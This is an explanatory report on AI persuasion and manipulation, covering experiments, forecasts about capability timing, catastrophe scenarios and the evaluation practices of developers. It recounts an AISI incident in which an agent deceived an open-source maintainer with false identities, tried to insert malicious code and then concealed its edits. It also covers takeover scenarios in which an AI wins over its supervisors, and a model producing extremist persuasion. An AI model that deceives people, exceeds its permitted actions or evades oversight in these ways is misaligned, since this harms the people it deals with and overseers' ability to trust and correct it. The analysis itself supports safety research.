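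The researchers consider an attempt harmful even if it fails, because it is meant to get around a person's judgment. To measure effects, they asked participants for their opinion before and after the conversation, then tested whether participants would act on it. Participants could first commit to something in principle and then commit money. The stakes were low because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical.

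The number of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer who finds fewer guilt trips in a model's transcripts can't assume that the model has less influence. But measuring only changes of opinion would miss failed attempts at manipulation. Results also differed between policy, finance and health, and between Britain, the United States and India.

The experiments provide less evidence about how often models manipulate people unprompted, because even the version of Gemini 3 Pro that wasn't instructed to use manipulative cues had a covert goal. The researchers had also told it not to deceive participants or make up information, so such cues might be more or less common in ordinary use.

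### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, one agent running on the model tried to deceive a real person. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project while working on a cybersecurity challenge. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

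Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across the seven models it tested, and the most serious came from this agent. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and could not be sure when this agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that a model can attempt this kind of manipulation unprompted, but it does not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

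The incident is also weak evidence of skill at modelling people. The agent researched the project's maintainers, but inventing supporters is a common trick that requires little knowledge of the target. The maintainer could also judge the code directly, regardless of what the false identities said. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a job or a relationship often has nothing comparable to inspect. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

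## Does social skill arrive before other capabilities?

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on social media that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes him as adding that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported the post as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

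The evidence since then is mixed. In tests during the second half of 2025, AI systems reached expert level in competition mathematics, contest programming and text persuasion within about three months. But in 2026 they still made more mistakes than ordinary adults about who had heard what in a conversation.

### The forecast and a rival one

Altman forecasts that AI will become superhuman at persuasion *well* before it becomes superhuman at general intelligence. The forecast could be wrong about the size of the gap, but hardly about the order, because a system that is better than people at everything must also be better at persuading them. A more informative question is whether social skill also comes before other specific skills, such as mathematics and programming.

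Altman returned to the subject in October 2025 in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler). He was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which flattered users though no one had planned it, shows how such an accident could begin.

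The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a competing forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They pointed out that participants in persuasion experiments usually have little or nothing at stake.

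The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this. Their AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money, but participants could lose at most a £1 bonus, and many people give to charity willingly. An AI system might therefore be superhuman at changing someone's view of rail fares and still be no better than a skilled fraudster at persuading them to hand over their savings.

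### Reasons to expect it early

A language model learns to predict text, and much of that text is people replying to one another. When it predicts the next comment in an argument, it directly practices anticipating how someone will respond, but it gets no such practice at a task like repairing a boiler. Developers then commonly train the model on human ratings, which rewards it for replies that people like.

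Chatbots also have far more conversations than any human persuader. Suppose a fundraiser has two ways of asking for a donation, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, she would have to try each version about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

times. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their whole careers, so she would need nearly eight careers to find out. If 100 million people each have one conversation with a chatbot in a week, the chatbot's developer has enough for the same test after about eight minutes.

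Human weaknesses also change slowly. A software company can fix a security flaw once somebody finds it, but people have no comparable fix for their susceptibility to flattery. A technique that works on people this year will probably still work next year, so the work a developer puts into finding it stays useful.

### Reasons to expect it late

The eight-minute test works only if the developer knows whether each attempt succeeded, and an ordinary conversation rarely reveals that. A user who replies "good point" may be convinced, polite or eager to leave. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which has helped reinforcement learning produce rapid gains. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to use where success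 is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Developers could pay people to say whether a conversation had changed their minds. Hackenburg's team paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute policy conversation cost about £2.80. A million would cost about £2.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a developer who wanted to reward a model for changes of opinion that lasted ten months would have to wait ten months for each round of results. Training is therefore likely to favour quick changes of mind, most of which fade.

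Training a model with simulated users is faster and cheaper than training it with real people, but the model may learn techniques that work less well on people, as Dezfouli's experiments with the two squares suggest.

Training a model to understand a particular person is even harder, because nobody can look up the right answer. The model receives what a user types but not what the user believes or leaves unsaid, and even the user may not know why an argument persuaded them.

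### Dates of tests and dates of models

The table below lists some of the clearest results, ordered by when researchers ran or published each test. An AI system may have had an ability for months or years before anyone tested for it, so the last column gives the system's age.

| Ability | Human standard | Date of test | AI system and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging personality from Facebook Likes | Matched or beat friends and family on average | 2015 (published) | Statistical model built for the study |
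| Short stories about beliefs | Roughly matched British adults | January 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Text persuasion | Beat ordinary adults when given a profile | 2025 (published) | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Competition mathematics | Reached the Olympiad gold-medal standard | July 2025 | Unreleased OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems |
| Contest programming | Beat the best university team | September 2025 | OpenAI system |
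| Text persuasion | Beat elite debaters | From October 2025 | Several, probably from May 2024 to August 2025 |
| Simple strategic games | Matched or beat ordinary adults | 2026 (published) | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Following who knows what in a group conversation | Below ordinary adults | 2026 | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
| Research mathematics and theoretical computer science | Solved problems that had defeated specialists | By October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic systems |

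In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A year later, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so.

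At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

The ability to do research took longer to arrive. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems.

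Tests showed expert-level mathematics and programming slightly before expert-level persuasion, but this order partly reflects when the tests were held. The Olympiad takes place every July, and the companies entered their newest systems. The persuasion experiments began in October 2025 because the researchers were ready then, and some of the models they tested were already old.

Hackenburg and colleagues used six models across their studies. Half of the policy conversations in the two debater studies had probably taken place by about November 2025, when only Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o were available. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024 but kept updating it. OpenAI (2024) reported in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* that GPT-4o solved only 13% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the Olympiad.

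If GPT-4o could beat elite debaters by itself when it came out, expert-level persuasion preceded expert-level mathematics by about a year. The AI's average lead over the debaters doesn't show that GPT-4o could, because stronger models may have raised the average. Rerunning the experiment with archived versions of older models would be a better test than comparing publication dates.

Comparing abilities within one model avoids some of the trouble with dates. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the same model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. By then, a single system was strong at both persuasion and programming.

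### "First" compared with whom?

Experts in persuasion are not very far ahead of everyone else. In Hackenburg's experiments, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points compared with a control conversation, and elite debaters shifted them by 8.3. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth, who shifted opinions by 7.2 points, about the same as professional canvassers (6.9).

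Champion persuaders are less than twice as effective as ordinary ones, so an AI system that has just caught up with ordinary persuaders would match champions before its effectiveness had doubled. The gap is much larger in mathematics, where most adults could not solve a single Olympiad problem. Even if AI improved at a similar pace in both, it would pass through the human range much faster in persuasion. Persuasion may therefore seem to arrive early partly because people differ so little at it.

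For the same reason, the table has no comparison with ordinary adults for mathematics or programming. A program that can write ten working lines of code is already better at programming than most people, so outperforming them is not a useful milestone.

AI tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length, and that result matters for judging whether AI has more insight into people. The unrestricted result is more useful for predicting AI's effect on a referendum, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down to match human volunteers.

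AI may also have reached expert level only in writing. The earlier system described in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim et al., 2021) debated professionals but could not match their rhetorical performance. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators or politicians. They also did not test speech or face-to-face conversation, where human persuaders may have an advantage, though they cite studies in which video added little to a political message's effect. AI could therefore be more persuasive than debaters typing to strangers but less persuasive than a salesman talking to a customer he has known for ten years.

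Whether AI learned to predict individuals before it gained other capabilities depends on the task. AI overtook people's friends at judging personality in 2015, a decade before it reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. But when Peng's digital twins predicted how people would answer unfamiliar questions in 2025, their predictions correlated only weakly with the real answers. To learn whether the twins were worse than people at this, researchers would still have to ask a friend or spouse of each participant to make the same predictions.

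### How long a task can AI complete?

Programming has a more continuous measure than winning a contest. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In the usual version, if a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

P = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *σ* is the same function that Chen's probes used to turn a score into a probability, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

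The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

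The doubling time in this trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Estimates for single models can be very rough. Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long.

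The formula also wrongly assumes that multiplying a task's time by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

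People can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than 27 hours to an AI with a 27-hour horizon. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that AI agents do substantially worse when graded on their work as a whole rather than on whether it passes automatic checks.

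The gap may be large in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, he found that the projected time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Those multiples depend on how he converted other benchmark scores into time horizons, but they are consistent with METR's own warnings.

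Social skill has no equivalent of the time horizon. A difficult conversation can take five minutes, and a longer one isn't necessarily harder. The available tests can show that an AI system outperformed a particular group of people at a particular task, but not whether its social skill is doubling faster than its programming skill.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus objected early on to treating METR's software trend as a trend in AI generally. Developers can produce large amounts of checked training data for software, and he argued that results might be quite different where they can't. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers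 rejected the resulting papers.

METR's newer tests support the idea of a gap, though the evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But performance on the design task had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Open-ended skill is therefore improving too, though METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to tell how fast.

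Social skill falls partly on each side of this gap. There is no single correct way to argue for a policy, but a researcher can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after an argument, and a fundraiser can count the money raised. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg's team used such measurements to train a model that chose more persuasive replies. Persuasion may have kept pace with mathematics partly because success is easy to score, at least in an experiment.

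Getachew and Saparov found that most models followed events better than characters' beliefs in program-generated stories. Checkable answers should have made AI excellent at following beliefs, since a program can generate a story and record exactly who saw what. Developers may have had little commercial reason to train for this, because customers pay for working code and rarely ask what a character in a story believes. If so, the weakness could disappear quickly once someone works on it. Learning what a real user privately believes would remain difficult, because the training would lack answers to check against.

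### Why the order matters

If AI systems became very persuasive several years before they could do much else, companies and governments could use them to influence voters, officials and judges, who would have no equally capable AI to check the claims or search for a hidden motive. Institutions would have to defend themselves with roughly the staff and procedures they have now. If the defensive skills came first, a regulator could have systems for checking claims ready before AI became very persuasive.

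AI systems have developed social skill and other capabilities more evenly than that. Systems that can write and test software at expert level can help secure a government's computers, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that this broader kind of resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. A persuasive AI system also may not reach many people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that logins and identity checks limit whom a system can reach, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes debating a policy with one.

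But a defender needs judgment as well as technical skill, and AI has lagged in judgment. The results on philosophical arguments suggest that an AI system may surpass people at winning arguments before it surpasses them at judging whether those arguments are good. Hackenburg's team also warns that a system with its own aims could sway the people who audit it. Those auditors could already use AI to check a long list of factual claims overnight, but they could rely on it much less to notice an important fact missing from the list.

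## How could the gap lead to catastrophe, and what would stop it?

An auditor who misses one omitted fact may approve one bad decision, but harm on the scale of a dictatorship or a financial collapse would take more than that. People could use persuasive AI to gain power, or an AI system with goals of its own could win over its supervisors. AI traders could outmanoeuvre the authorities that keep markets stable, and whole societies could come to rely on advice they can't check. None of this has happened on a large scale, and the evidence is much better for some steps in these scenarios than for others.

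### Power for whoever owns the persuader

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* that he expected money and power to flow to whoever controlled persuasive AI tools. He imagined news feeds that choose what people see, chatbots that developers retrain to spread an ideology, and a "coach" that reads a conversation and tells its user what to say next.

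A large movement or a rich government has more money and more data about people, so it could build better tools, win more followers and collect even more data. Kokotajlo thought this would probably lead to fewer and stronger ideologies. A society divided this way would also be worse at noticing and solving other problems, including the risks of AI.

Small advantages could be enough, because they compound. If a message spreads 10% better than its rivals in every round of sharing, after 20 rounds it will have gained on them by a factor of about 6.7 (1.1²⁰), as long as there are still new people to reach.

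AI systems can now be more persuasive than professional canvassers. Kokotajlo expected such a system to learn from millions of conversations which challenge and then which change of subject would wear down a certain type of person. Instead, the AI that beat the canvassers mostly made a lot of factual claims, and giving an AI a profile of the listener has usually made it only slightly more persuasive. Persuasion as a route to catastrophe therefore depends more on getting people to listen than on modelling them well.

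Most persuaders would struggle to reach many people, but a company or government that runs a popular assistant already has an audience. Finding a model that will attempt harmful persuasion is not much of an obstacle either. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments when asked to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS. The paper also warns that attackers may be able to get around safeguards where they exist. These results don't show whether such arguments succeed in persuading people.

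Most of a conversation's effect fades within months, but a campaign only needs voters to hold an opinion on election day. The campaign could also repeat the conversation. If each monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40% of the effect survived until the next one, the total would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. That assumes every conversation works as well as the first, and people may well get tired of them.

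Rival persuaders could cancel each other out. Kokotajlo considered a more hopeful possibility, that the truth would prevail if every side had good software for making arguments. He thought this unlikely because two decades of the internet did not seem to have had that effect. In later experiments, people were poor at noticing false claims, but an AI required to be accurate was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Competition may therefore favour the truth where someone enforces accuracy, but it offers little protection in a country where the government controls every major assistant.

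Kokotajlo himself expected slow progress and better defences. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment.

### Winning over the supervisors

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world, including social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the system could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. In Bostrom's scenario, the system prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, then carries out its plan openly. It might start with poor social skills and use its ability in AI research to improve them.

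An AI system might need to persuade only the engineer who decides whether a warning is a false alarm, or the manager who approves the system's release. That may not require a "superpower", which Bostrom defined as an ability that substantially exceeds everything the rest of civilisation can muster. AI persuasion is far below that level.

For this to end badly, the system must have a goal that conflicts with its supervisors' goals, they must accept its argument, and nobody else can be in a position to stop what follows. There is some evidence that a model may try, since an agent in AISI's cybersecurity test used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer refused, but an agent can try again elsewhere. If one maintainer in 100 gave in, an agent that approached 300 of them would have a

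1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of at least one success. In practice, maintainers can warn one another, so the later attempts would probably be less likely to work.

Training could also make a system good at convincing its supervisors even if the system has no plan to do so. Asking someone whether an explanation sounded convincing is easier than having an expert check whether it was correct. A developer who relies on the easier method will tend to get a system that is better at convincing people than at giving correct explanations.

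Requiring several people to agree helps if they judge independently. If a system has a 20% chance of persuading any one reviewer, its chance of persuading all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if all three rely on the same summary written by the system, the chance could be close to 20%.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison. The persuasion experiments partly support him, since an AI that out-argued elite debaters moved people by only about 14 points out of 100. But a modest ability to persuade could be enough, because a system that wins over its supervisor gains whatever powers the supervisor has.

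### A central bank that traders can read

A central bank directly controls only very short-term interest rates. Mortgages and business loans depend largely on longer-term rates, which investors set by trading bonds. The bank therefore tells investors how it will respond to changes in the economy, and long-term rates start to move before it acts. Brunnermeier describes this as recruiting the market. The bank also learns from bond prices, because they reflect what many investors know.

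He worries that AI could make this relationship lopsided. A central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions are public, so AI systems can use them to learn how it will react. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models play members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, who read economic reports, debated the options and voted. The simulation predicted decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, equivalent to 15 of 16 meetings. But the Fed usually signals its decisions in advance, and some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

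Meanwhile, the bank could find the market harder to interpret. If investors sell bonds because they fear inflation, the bank can infer that fear from the price. But if AI traders sell for reasons that nobody can translate into human terms, the bank learns only that the price has fallen.

Traders could then deliberately make raising interest rates more harmful than leaving them alone. Suppose a rise would cost the economy 2 units in lost growth, while leaving rates alone would cost 5 in higher inflation. Large funds then borrow heavily to buy bonds that would lose value if rates rose. A rise would now bankrupt the funds and do another 10 units of damage.

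| | Cost of raising rates | Cost of leaving them alone | Bank's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funds borrow | 2 | 5 | Raise |
| After the funds borrow | 12 | 5 | Leave alone |

The funds profit by changing which choice is best for the bank. Economists call this financial dominance, and human traders can do it too. With AI, the trap might be much harder to see. Brunnermeier compares it to AlphaGo's move 37, because officials would be puzzled at first and realise only later that they had no way to avoid a rescue.

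It is unclear whether AI traders would cooperate well enough to do this. Rajan cites work in which AI agents learned to coordinate their trading without instructions. Brunnermeier cites a study by Anand and colleagues (2025) that found more coordination among simple trial-and-error learners than among language models. Rajan also asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. Chatbots that differ in this way could still all sell the same bond at the same time, and Rajan suggests that such correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger. In the 1987 stock market crash, many funds drove prices down further without planning to, because they were following similar automatic rules to sell as prices fell.

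Central banks can use AI too. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) describes 30 simulated traders, each with its own biases and attitude to risk, that read transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates. A central bank could use them to test a draft statement. The simulation would be less useful if real traders relied on private models that reasoned differently. Even then, a regulator with the power to demand a fund's borrowing figures could see how much it has borrowed without understanding its strategy.

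### Blunt rules, coin tosses and separate markets

Brunnermeier's remedies are meant to work even if the authorities don't understand the traders. He would start by replacing finely tuned rules with strict, simple ones. A finely tuned rule might set different capital requirements for dozens of types of loan, and a clever bank can look for loans that just qualify for a lower requirement. A simple rule might require £5 of capital for every £100 of lending, whatever the loan. Brunnermeier admits this is a retreat, because it penalises safe and risky lending alike. It may also encourage banks to make riskier loans, which can earn more on the same capital.

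Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whom they would rescue in a crisis, so that nobody can count on it. Brunnermeier expects AI systems to work out the hidden rule from a bank's past behaviour. He argues that only a genuinely random choice, within limits the bank announces, would remain unpredictable. Suppose a risky position gains 10 if a rescue comes and loses 30 if it doesn't. With a probability *q* of rescue, the position is worth taking only if

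10*q* − 30(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means that *q* must be above 75%. A bank that tossed a coin would make the position a losing bet, even for a trader who knew the odds.

However, the bank would have to let a market fail because a coin came up tails, even if a rescue was justified. Brunnermeier says that promises not to rescue anyone aren't credible, because officials have to decide quickly and with little information, and a coin toss would hardly make refusing easier. Unpredictability also has drawbacks in ordinary times. Saphir notes that central banks' move towards clearer communication is widely credited with calming markets.

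He also proposes separate markets, one for slow, simple trades and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast market broke down, people could still trade in the slow one, which would also keep human traders in practice. But splitting trading this way would make it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other in normal times. It might also be hard to keep AI out of the slow market, since a person can type in an order that an AI system chose.

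Without such a fallback, an emergency off switch for AI trading could make a crisis worse. Firms would suddenly lose trades that protected them against losses, and the market would lose most of its buyers and sellers.

Another safeguard is to make a person approve any trade above a certain size. If the threshold is too high, the AI system makes consequential trades unchecked, and if it is too low, people start approving everything. The person also has to understand the trades. Suppose an AI trader proposes 1,000 trades a day, of which ten are harmful, and the person has time to reject 50. If they can't tell which trades are harmful, they will stop only about one harmful trade every two days, but their signature will still make someone liable for the ones they approve.

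Approval works better when the person approving can check the result without following the reasoning behind it. In AISI's test, the maintainer could do this by reading the code.

Rajan thinks policy changes like these need more experience and debate. Blunt limits on borrowing are the easiest to defend now, because they would also help against reckless human traders. Random rescues make sense only if AI traders learn to predict central banks well enough to trap them.

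### Advice that nobody can check

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. An assistant earns trust by giving good directions and recipes, where its user can see the results. The user may then trust it about a pension or an election, where mistakes take years to show or never show at all.

Each step may be sensible, but people lose skills and alternatives along the way. Brunnermeier gives the example of satellite navigation, which has made paper maps harder to buy and people worse at finding their way without it. He also expects dependence on AI to reinforce itself. The more people use AI, the more its developers learn from them, which improves the systems and encourages more use. As more AI agents interact, the world also becomes harder for people to follow, so they delegate more.

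There are early signs that people like some of the advice that could weaken their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a relatively small but meaningful number of real conversations with Claude that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply.

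Users may be approving of something they would later regret, or they may want someone else to decide. The second is harder to call a harm, since people have long deferred to doctors and lawyers.

Dependence becomes more dangerous when everyone relies on the same few systems. A flaw in a widely used model affects all its users at once, whereas a bad financial adviser harms a few hundred clients. Brunnermeier wants central banks to test whether the financial system would keep working if such a model failed, fell under an attacker's control or suddenly became unavailable. When card payments failed during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, people could pay only because cash was available as a backup.

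He would also make it easy to switch between AI companies. Rajan warns that such measures may make ownership less concentrated but the models more alike. A bank could then change supplier and still have a model that fails in the same cases.

### An adviser on the user's side

If one AI system is trying to influence someone, another could help them resist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's employees for one week in December 2025. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants said they would pay for a similar service.

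Anthropic also secretly varied which model represented each person. People represented by Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, got objectively better outcomes than those represented by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, there were 69 participants, and those with the weaker agents did not know they were losing out.

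These were small deals between colleagues, but the result supports Rajan's point that the contest may be between people who all have AI. An adviser can narrow the gap between a person and an AI system, but it can also open a gap between people with good advisers and people with poor ones, who may not know that they need better advisers.

The user also has to trust the adviser. A panel of AI systems could check its advice, but Brunnermeier argues that somebody would then have to judge the panel. A hundred near-copies of one model will make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little more informative than a single opinion. Checkers from different developers would be more informative, though they might still share blind spots or learn to cooperate with each other.

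Brunnermeier proposes that no company should release a model unless the regulator already has a more capable one. The regulator would probably have to get that model from one of the companies it regulates, and would then have to decide whether to trust it.

Advisers are likely to help most with narrow jobs, such as comparing a contract with what the salesman said. Someone who chooses a trustworthy adviser before persuasive systems become very strong can also use it as a filter against them, but waiting may let one of those systems choose the adviser.

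### Is it easier to catch a liar than to be one?

Defenders may have a natural advantage. A person or AI system only has to notice a suspicious pattern to recognise an adversary, while the deceiver has to keep a false story consistent and adapt it whenever the target responds. The defender doesn't need to know what the deceiver wants. Alon's receiver, for example, detected opponents it could not model.

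This advantage grows with time. If a target has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong each day, the chance of noticing within 100 days is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A fraudster who needs only one phone call faces much less risk. People may also have evolved to be hard for strangers to manipulate quickly, because those who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly. This argument is less reassuring about an assistant that someone has used every day for a year and no longer treats as a stranger.

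Defenders also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Users would soon ignore warnings that were wrong about ten times out of eleven.

No experiment has yet shown that defence is easier overall. Kokotajlo points out that the balance between weapons and armour has shifted several times in history, and that AI persuaders can learn faster than earlier propagandists because they get constant feedback from the whole population. Defenders learn only from the persuasion attempts that somebody notices.

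### The price of suppressing the skill

Developers could try to make AI systems worse at modelling people, but that would also make the systems less helpful. For example, someone who asks how to delete a folder may wrongly believe they have a backup, and a good assistant has to notice this before it answers.

AI systems also need this skill to learn what people value, because nobody can write down everything they care about. In a common form of training, a person picks the better of two replies, and the training records the choice but not the reason. If someone picked the shorter reply because they were in a hurry, a system that learns only that they like short replies will serve them badly when they have time to read. A system that could infer the reason would make fewer such mistakes.

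Brunnermeier suggests building on this by leaving an AI system's objective deliberately incomplete. The system would treat its instructions as evidence about what people want and learn the rest from their behaviour. He cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), who argue that such a system has a reason to accept human oversight.

For example, suppose a system is considering an action that has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Asking a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person will stop the harmful action. If the person is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth

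0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Once the person is wrong more than a third of the time, the system does better by acting alone. A system that understands people well therefore has a reason to defer to them only while their judgment is good enough, and manipulation or long dependence could make that judgment worse.

The skill can also protect the people most at risk. The model in Williams's experiment singled out vulnerable users and encouraged their harmful plans, but an assistant would also have to recognise those users to steer them towards help.

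Suppressing AI's ability to model human minds would do little to prevent the kind of persuasion that now works best, which is making dozens of factual claims and takes no deep understanding of the listener. Developers could instead stop rewarding models for users' immediate approval, require accuracy and limit what assistants store about people. An assistant could then still notice what its user believes, such as that there is a backup.

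## Which evaluations would give early warning?

Google tests how far its leading models can change people's beliefs and behaviour before it releases them. OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked risks in 2025 and prefers to monitor its products after release. Neither practice shows whether a model understands people better than people understand it. Researchers could measure that by having people and models predict each other's behaviour. They could also adapt several existing experiments to test whether insight into people is making AI more persuasive.

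### What developers check now

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of these five conditions persuasion failed. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

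The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks OpenAI was researching. An outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon.

OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks is weaker now, since large experiments have shown that researchers can measure persuasion, though not the harm it does. The last of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk, that its harm be immediate or irreversible, still supports dropping persuasion, because most of a conversation's effect fades within months. But if an AI system talks its supervisor into giving it access to a bank's accounts, the damage may be quick and permanent.

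OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company meets several laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

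OpenAI can monitor real users, which may reveal a network of accounts running a propaganda campaign. But monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun, and there is no such network to detect when an assistant nudges one user in a private conversation.

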